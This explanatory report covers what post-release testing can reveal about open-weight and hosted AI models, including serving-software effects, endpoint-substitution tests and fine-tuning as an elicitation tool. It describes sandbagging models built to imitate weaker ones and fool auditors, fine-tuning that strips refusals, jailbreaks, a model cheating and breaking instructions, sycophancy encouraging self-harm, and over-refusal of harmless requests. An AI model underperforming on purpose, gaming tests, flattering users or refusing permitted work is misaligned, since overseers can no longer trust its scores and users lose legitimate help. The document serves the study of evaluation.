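# What testing after release can and cannot reveal about open-weight AI models

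## Hosted models, open weights and what a test result describes

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest published models have more than a trillion of them. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, they determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a partner company runs. Users send it requests, usually through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and never receive the weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are hosted.

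Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, covers most of the open-weight families that matter in late 2026, namely Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, MiniMax, Meta's Llama and Muse, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron, to which one should add Amazon's Ergo and the French company Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in October according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best hosted models by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

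Most open-weight models are often called "open source" but do not meet the stricter sense of the term, which includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that ships the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can easily check whether that data included the questions of a public benchmark.

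Government institutes, companies and academics test both hosted and open-weight models after release, but a bad result has different consequences for each. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

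### Checkpoints and derivatives

A developer saves the weights many times during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. One product name can cover several checkpoints, such as a base version that only continues text, a chat version and a later update. Testers examine particular checkpoints, even when a headline gives only the product name.

Fine-tuning is further training from an existing checkpoint, on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Developers use it to teach a model to hold a conversation and to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can use it to teach the model something else, including to stop refusing.

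Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, much like rounding prices to the nearest ten cents. A trillion weights fill two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The newsletter Understanding AI discusses Kimi K2 Thinking, which has more than a trillion weights and comes as a download of over 600 gigabytes. That is about five bits per weight, so the published file is already at low precision. One user ran a copy quantized even further on a home computer, where it produced half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second. Rounding changes the calculation slightly at every step, and how much that matters depends on the model and the task.

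Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights, without any training. People can also edit weights directly by identifying which ones produce a particular behaviour and changing them.

A model made in any of these ways from another model's weights is a derivative, and it can have derivatives of its own. Most developers publish weights on Hugging Face. The site holds more than three million public models, and people have built more than 170,000 derivatives on Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Most derivatives are presumably harmless adaptations to a language or a trade, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

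### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

When a tester asks a model for something dangerous and gets nothing useful back, there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different kind of test. The model may be unable to produce it. It may be able to but tend to decline. Or it may have complied, and a filter outside the model blocked the answer before it reached the user.

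A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly or whether it can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The result depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance. A poor score may therefore reflect too little effort by the tester. A good score is strong evidence of ability unless the model cheated or had seen the answers.

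Propensity is what a model tends to do when no one is forcing a particular behavior. One example is how often it breaks an instruction in order to finish a task. A model's capability does not determine how often it does this.

Safeguard strength is how hard it is to obtain harmful help from the model or from the service around it. To measure it, a tester tries to defeat the safeguards and records how often the attack succeeds or how much work it takes. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround the model, such as content classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of use, and account bans. The tendency to refuse is a propensity when requests are ordinary, but testing whether it holds up when someone tries to get around it measures safeguard strength.

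Evaluators report what a model can do separately from how well it follows instructions and how well its safeguards hold. The security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model's successes in multistage attacks and its violations of instructions as findings of separate evaluations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model had a strong ability to build cyberattacks and, as a separate result, that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, makes a similar division in its best-practice document for evaluators, which excludes adversarial testing of safeguards from its scope.

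### The configuration

Whatever a test measures, it measures on a particular arrangement of model, software and circumstances. The word for this here is configuration, and it has five parts:

- the weights;
- the numerical precision and the serving software, meaning the program that loads the weights and runs them;
- the safeguards outside the model;
- the prompts and settings, including the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words;
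- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

Few people would expect a model with a web browser to score the same as one without, but the effect of serving software, the program that runs the weights, is less obvious. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which Pape and colleagues kept weights, prompts, settings, precision and hardware the same and changed only the serving software. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one checkpoint spanned 16.6 percentage points across five programs. Some of the spread came from default settings that a careful user could correct, and some from small numerical differences that arise when the software is tuned for speed. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, also varied by 8.9 points on identical weights. So the strength of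 a safeguard depends on the serving software even when the safeguard is entirely within the weights. Yet among research papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only about 36 percent named the serving software.

Similar differences appear between commercial hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b, and their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, varied by 9.5 points. Customers cannot see this difference from the model's name.

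Who decides each part depends on how the user gets the model.

| Part of the configuration | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, who can replace them at any time | Whoever holds the copy |
| Precision and serving software | Developer or hosting partner | Whoever runs the copy |
| Safeguards outside the model | Developer or hosting partner | Whoever runs the copy, who may use none |
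| Prompts and settings | Shared: the host can add a system prompt and set limits, the user writes the request | Whoever runs the copy |
| Tools | Shared: the host supplies some, the user may connect others | Whoever runs the copy |

The table needs a few qualifications. Some developers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them through an API, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of tampering used this route. The developer still holds the resulting weights, though, and can inspect the training data or withdraw the service. For the right-hand column, Lambert lists open-weight licences with revenue thresholds and rules on acceptable use, many of them untested in court, but a licence is a legal constraint and does not change the model file. The resources needed to run and modify a model limit its use more firmly than a licence does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026)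 point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

Many people use open-weight models through another company's service. The left-hand column describes their situation better, with the hosting company in the developer's place. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform for comparing chatbots, whose operators were in this position. Some of their suppliers may have served quantized versions of open models without saying so. The operators also could not verify whether a proprietary model's answer came from the language model alone or whether other software had routed, rewritten or supplemented it. One open model needed its own system prompt to perform comparably with the rest.

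Published scores mix hosted systems with open-weight models. Mozilla lists open-weight models on the same index as the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that the two hosted models were "scored as deployed systems with fallbacks", so another model may have answered some of the questions. This is a reasonable way to score a product but a poor way to learn what one set of weights can do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

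### An invented example

Suppose a developer offers a checkpoint through its API, behind a content classifier that reads every request and every draft answer and blocks those that look dangerous. One tester examines the service. The developer then publishes the same checkpoint, and another tester runs it on a private server with no classifier. Let everything else be equal, including the system prompt and the tools. Both testers run four tests, with these invented results:

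| Test | Behind the classifier | Private server |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mathematics problems, solved | 164 | 160 |
| 100 coding tasks, model breaks an instruction | 12 | 13 |
| 100 virology questions, answered correctly | 39 | 60 |
| 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks, usable answer obtained | 2 | 30 |

The classifier should not affect answers to mathematics problems, so the two mathematics scores should agree, and they do. The gap is 2 percentage points, and models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same questions will differ a little. With about 81 percent correct on 200 questions, that randomness gives each score a standard error of at most √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The classifier should not affect the count of broken instructions either, so those counts should also agree unless the hosted service added a hidden system prompt telling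 the model to be careful about instructions.

The virology scores may differ. Suppose the classifier blocked 35 of the 100 questions and the model answered 39 of the remaining 65 correctly. A tester who counts blocked questions as wrong would report 39 percent, while one who leaves them out would report 60 percent (39/65), the same score as on the private server. Those scores match only because the blocked questions in this example were no harder than the others. A classifier that looks for advanced virology would probably block the hard ones first. Either way, a tester using the API measures the model's capability with the safeguard in place and has to guess how much the safeguard changed the result.

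On the harmful requests the results ought to differ. The model itself refused 70 of the 100 and complied with 30, and the classifier stopped 28 of those 30. The success rate of the attack is a product:

share the model answers × share the classifier misses = 0.30 × 2/30 = 0.02

An attack success rate of 0.02 measured through an API does not show whether the model refused 98 of 100 requests by itself or relied on a separate classifier to block some of them. The difference shows up once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the classifier. In this example, the attack then succeeds 30 times in 100 on the model that relied on its classifier, and still only twice on the one that refused by itself, at least until somebody fine-tunes the refusals away.

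Suppose somebody trains the published checkpoint on a few hundred examples of compliance, and the modified copy now answers 95 of the 100 harmful requests. Neither tester made a mistake, but they could not have tested this copy because it did not exist at the time.

### One test, many configurations

A test examines one configuration, or a handful at best. While a model stays hosted, its developer limits which configurations users can reach, and an outside tester can hope to try a fair sample of them. Publishing the weights removes the developer's limits on all five parts at once. People can then change the weights themselves, as far as their skill and money allow. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the British government's AI testing body, says that tests which only feed in inputs and read outputs are useful but do not cover risks from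 modified versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. The risk from an unmodified model can change too because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a different deployment environment can alter what is at stake while the model's capabilities stay the same.

Testing a few configurations of an open-weight model can show that it has a dangerous capability, but cannot by itself rule out that capability in the other configurations that publication permits. If a tester gets a published checkpoint to build a working cyberattack, anyone with similar skill and equipment can set up the same configuration and do it again, so the finding holds however many derivatives follow. If a tester fails, the result applies only to that checkpoint, those prompts and that amount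 of effort. Drawing a broader conclusion requires evidence about what modification can add, what resources it requires, and which modified versions people actually make and use. The term "after release" can also be ambiguous. Z.ai, for example, presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights until August 28 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

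## Testing a hosted model after release

An outsider tests a hosted model by sending it requests, usually through the same API that customers pay for. If the tester finds a fault, such as a working jailbreak, they report it along with the prompts that triggered it, and the developer decides what to change. The developer can train a new checkpoint, go back to an old one, rewrite the system prompt, adjust a classifier or repair the serving software. No user holds a copy of the faulty version, so the change reaches everyone, including people who were exploiting the fault. The tester then runs the test again.

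A retest needs new prompts of the same kind as well as the original ones, because a developer can block the original prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of tests on 78 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Questions are harder to keep private when the model is hosted, because every test sends them through the developer's servers. Some evaluators get better terms than customers do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators who test Anthropic's models before release use API settings under which the company does not store the content.

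In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published two retests on newer models than those originally tested. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues checked whether recent models would still try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had improved and almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any jailbreak. In the *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model.

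An old attack that still works is clear evidence that nobody repaired the weakness, or that the repair did not carry over. An attack that stops working is weaker evidence of a repair, because the developer may have changed the training for some other reason or added a filter that recognises a published prompt.

A repair may also make an attack more expensive without stopping it, which a retest that records only success or failure would not show. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimated costs instead. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many different harmful requests) below an estimated $14,000.

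### Three faults in Claude's service

In August 2025, some Claude users began to complain that its answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August there were enough complaints to prompt an investigation, which found three separate faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, gives the causes and dates of the faults.

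| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Routing corrected from September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back September 2 |
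| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back September 4 to 12 |

All three faults were in the serving software or in how it distributed requests, so answers got worse although nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

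An outside tester would also have had trouble finding the fault. In mid-August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If the system had routed each request independently, a tester sending 200 requests would have expected 1.6 of them to be misrouted, with a 20 percent chance that none were (0.992^200 ≈ 0.20). But the routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message. A tester working in one long session would most likely have seen nothing wrong, but could otherwise have seen bad answers repeatedly.

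Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records that the company had deployed fixes for all the causes it had identified by September 12 and declared the incident resolved on September 17. The postmortem mentions no retest by an outside party. According to the postmortem, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, so a successful retest on Anthropic's own API would have given Bedrock's customers little information. Anthropic also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

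### ChatGPT's changes in 2023

Those faults were accidents, but developers also change hosted models on purpose, and customers may find out only from changes in the answers. Such changes became a subject of public debate in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. Asked whether a number was prime and told to reason step by step, GPT-4 was right 84.0 percent of the time in March and 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March.

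Many readers concluded from the study by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version had looked for divisors. The programming test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the output would run exactly as written, so the June version lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct.

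The revised study, which produced the percentages above, has 500 primes and 500 composites. It only partly answers the criticism, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, while Narayanan and Kapoor had picked composites with no small factors. About 67 percent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who called every number prime except those would get all the primes and 67 percent of the composites right, scoring about 84 percent without doing any division. GPT-4's March score is therefore compatible with guessing from the last digit, although Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers closely and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

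GPT-4's behaviour clearly changed. In June it did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. A company that had built a product around the old behaviour would have had to repair the product, even if the model's capabilities had not changed. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" in general whether the models were improving or declining.

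Outsiders could have this argument only because OpenAI still offered both versions through its API as dated snapshots. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that OpenAI kept a snapshot for a few months at the time. Once either snapshot was removed, nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

### Checking which model an endpoint serves

An endpoint is an address where the developer or another host offers a particular model. Asking the model for its name is a poor way to check which model the endpoint serves, since a system prompt can make it give a different name. A better check is to compare many of its answers with answers from a copy known to be genuine.

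Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from the endpoint, and as many from a reference copy. Chance alone will make the two sets differ even if the model is the same. The test therefore asks whether answers differ more between the sets than within them. To compare two answers to the same prompt, it lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is then

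average matches between two reference answers + average matches between two endpoint answers − 2 × average matches between one of each

Suppose, in an invented example, that two reference answers match at 6 positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 8, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 5. The distance is 6 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 4. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

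To judge whether 4 is large, the tester can use a permutation test. A program pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the distance again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. Since the split doesn't depend on where each answer came from, the new distances show how large a distance chance alone can produce. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.012, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 the tester concludes that the endpoint is not serving the reference model in the reference way.

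In trials, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

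Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights for all four, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was. An audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

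#### Different answers and worse answers

An endpoint that fails a test is not necessarily bad. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their scores. A customer may care more about the scores, which Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measures directly. The company, which benchmarks models and hosts, ran its own reference copies of six open-weight models and tested both the copies and the commercial endpoints on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. An index of 100 means the endpoint did as well as the reference copy.

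| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

The company counts an endpoint as below the reference only when its whole 95 percent confidence interval is under 100. By that measure, 24 of 103 endpoints were below the reference, far more than the two or three expected by chance if every endpoint were faithful.

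Quantization made little difference. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits did as well as the 8-bit reference. Capping the length of the output did more damage, because it can cut off a reasoning model before it reaches an answer. One endpoint for GLM-5.3 stopped at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6 percent on the scientific questions, compared with 63.6 percent for the reference. Somebody who used that endpoint to test for dangerous scientific knowledge would badly underestimate the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the cap. The results can also go out of date. Artificial Analysis took its measurements between October 8 and November 4, 2026, and a host can change its settings at any time.

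#### Hosts that try to hide a substitution

A dishonest host could avoid easily noticed changes such as output caps, and instead send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available checks against several such tricks in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could tell a quantized model from the original with only 48 to 52 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. On the smaller models in the study, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time. A host that recognises benchmark questions can also defeat any test that uses well-known prompts, by sending those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute.

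A strict test for model substitution will wrongly flag some honest hosts, because hosts choose their own temperature (the setting for how random the words are), repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A more lenient test will miss real substitutions. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these settings. The tester runs the claimed model locally and computes how improbable each of the host's answers is under that model. A host's settings shift the improbability of all its answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The program therefore adjusts for the common shift first, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.

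In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, this method with 200 requests had at least a 69 percent chance of catching a host that replaced a tenth of its answers. It raised a false alarm on honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. Two earlier methods, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, never caught substitution at that level once the researchers had made them equally tolerant of honest variation. The honest endpoints were real, but the researchers simulated the cheating by mixing answers from different models. The new method almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, taken from the developer's own platform and sampled at default settings.

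All of this requires the genuine weights for comparison, which nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has for Claude or the main GPT models. An outsider can still keep a sample of old answers from an API and compare it with new ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can show that something has changed, but not what. An outsider can also check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study from March 2026, used this method on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. It found that at one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically distinct from the official ones. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a reseller, since the test covers only the answers collected.

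Developers could make checks easier by returning the probability the model assigned to each token, which Cai and colleagues found to be stronger evidence than text. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the top 20 candidates for each token, and Anthropic's returned none. Secure hardware that certifies which program is running would provide even stronger evidence, but the host has to install it.

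### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

A tester who knows exactly which model is behind an endpoint may still not know whether a refusal came from the service's filters (an API refusal) or from the model itself (a model refusal). Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on December 1, reports the two separately. The index covers 56 models and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It tests hosted models through their developers' endpoints and open-weight models on local machines with no safety classifier.

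The stated reason is to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. This is fair but incomplete, because a motivated person with the weights could also fine-tune them. With this approach, a filter can also raise a hosted model's score above an open-weight model's. Counting API refusals separately helps correct for this, but it does not show how the model would behave without the filter. Suppose a service blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before the model receives them, and the model declines 38 of the remaining 40 and answers 2. Without the filter, it might have answered anywhere between 2 and 62. To narrow that range, the tester would need the developer to switch the filter off.

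Where a service does not label its blocks, testers have to infer them from the replies. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and Jovanović (2026) sent the same 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. *RefusalBench* reports that using Anthropic's API multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 21, though the more cautious of two calculations gives a range of 6 to 78. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8 percent had the same reason code, which the researchers took as a sign that the refusals came from the service and not from the weights. That is plausible but not proven, because training can also teach a model to refuse in one stock form.

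Weidener and colleagues also found a decline that a retest with only harmful requests would have missed, which is a reason to include harmless requests in every retest. They measured how well each model told risky prompts from harmless ones by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of risky prompts it refused. This figure was 65 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at catching the risky prompts.

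The developer's logs could show which filter acted, which server answered and which checkpoint that server was running. Outside auditors usually see none of this. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes them as normally limited to a fixed user interface, with no control over sampling or logging. The public knows that 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in August 2025 only because Anthropic counted them and published the figure. Only the developer can look up how many accounts had used a jailbreak before an outsider reported it.

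Testing through an ordinary API also doesn't show how fine-tuning would change the result. Two hosted models with no filter might each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests, even if one would lose its refusals after training on fifty examples and the other only after fifty thousand. Testers could find this difference only once the developer sold access to fine-tuning or published the weights.

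## What testers can do once they hold the weights

A downloaded checkpoint stays available as long as somebody keeps a copy, unlike a hosted snapshot, which its developer can withdraw. Testers can therefore run new tests on old models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 open-weight models, some from 2024, using transcripts that other researchers published in 2025. Two testers can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents.

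To see how much results varied on their own, they also compared answers to 120 harmless prompts whose wording stayed the same. The share of prompts that a model answered differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83 points, or one prompt in 120. Another team should not expect such close agreement unless it also matches the rest of the configuration, because serving software alone can change a score by many points.

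The developer never receives the test questions, so testers can keep them secret for as long as they want. The developer also cannot recognise a tester's account and treat it differently, or suspend the account because a test for dangerous abilities looks like misuse.

Testers who hold the weights can also fine-tune the model and read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An ordinary API allows neither. The developer of a hosted model could grant an auditor both kinds of access, but would then choose the auditor, whereas nobody needs permission once the weights are public. UK AISI counts audits with full access among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

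### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Brief training can help a tester tell whether a model that scores poorly lacks a skill or has it but does not show it. Suppose a model writes broken programs. The tester trains it on one correct program, and it then solves most of a varied set of new problems. One program is far too little to learn programming from, so the model probably had the skill already. Longer training makes this inference weaker, because it can teach the skill.

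To find out how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden skills they can measure another way. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used the password to measure the hidden skill, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning without the password.

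On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole solution. Examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. A small model that had been locked from the start of its training could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as unlocking one that had been locked afterwards.

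When the examples came from a weaker model, fine-tuning often left the locked model well below the level it reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the successful ones. This recovered most of the programming skill but worked poorly in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so gave few correct answers to reward. Fine-tuning is therefore least reliable where the model is more skilled than the testers, because they can't write good examples and may not recognise a good answer.

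Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Their definition deliberately excludes what fine-tuning might add. For an open-weight model, it matters less whether fine-tuning uncovers a skill or teaches it, because if fifty examples produce a dangerous skill, a malicious user can train on the same fifty.

### An auditing game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at UK AISI to find out whether testers could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked to sandbag. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five. It had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which it could also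 train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50 percent.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
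| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless: a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team was right about one of the five models, Oak. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it was right about two, Cedar and Maple, but it no longer suspected Oak. Coin flips would have got two or three right on average. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence.

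Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the word probabilities of a real, weaker Llama model, so its mistakes looked genuine. But fine-tuning it on a single correct transcript raised its scores above the level it reached with the password. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it later, Oak improved by 35 percentage points. The password had added only 13, so the gain from training overstated how much ability Oak had been hiding.

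Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions after training on one example, and the blue team still suspected it. Most models reached nearly perfect scores at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could copy the winning game. The researchers had left tic-tac-toe out of the contest for Yew and Oak because it often timed out with them, and when it did, identical weights could score quite differently on different machines.

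Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tested task before relying on a score. This suits a tester who wants to know what harm an open-weight model could help someone do, since any gain from training counts, whether or not the model had been hiding the skill. But the tester has to train the model on each task of concern. After training on one task, Cedar also improved on others, but Oak, whose sandbagging was narrower, barely did. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests uncovered no hidden skill in either.

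Adding random noise to the weights might also expose sandbagging, by disrupting whatever suppresses a skill before it damages the skill itself. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists this method, which requires the weights, among five proposed approaches to detection. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, the best noisy version scored about 9 percent higher than the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and about 4 percent higher where it was not. The results varied too much for such a small difference to identify a sandbagging model.

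The game's results do not give a general detection rate because it involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in a trial round. The red team had also trained the sandbagging directly into the weights. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning, or it might resist the training better than Cedar did.

### What input-only tests miss

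A tester who can only write prompts finds a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because a better prompt may always exist. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how far above that bound a tester can get by changing the model. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it with eight unlearning methods, each meant to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They kept eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways, five that searched for effective prompts and six that changed the weights or activations.

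One unlearning method reduced the original model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology from 70 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28 percent, but the best attack that modified the model itself raised it to 66. A tester without the weights would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

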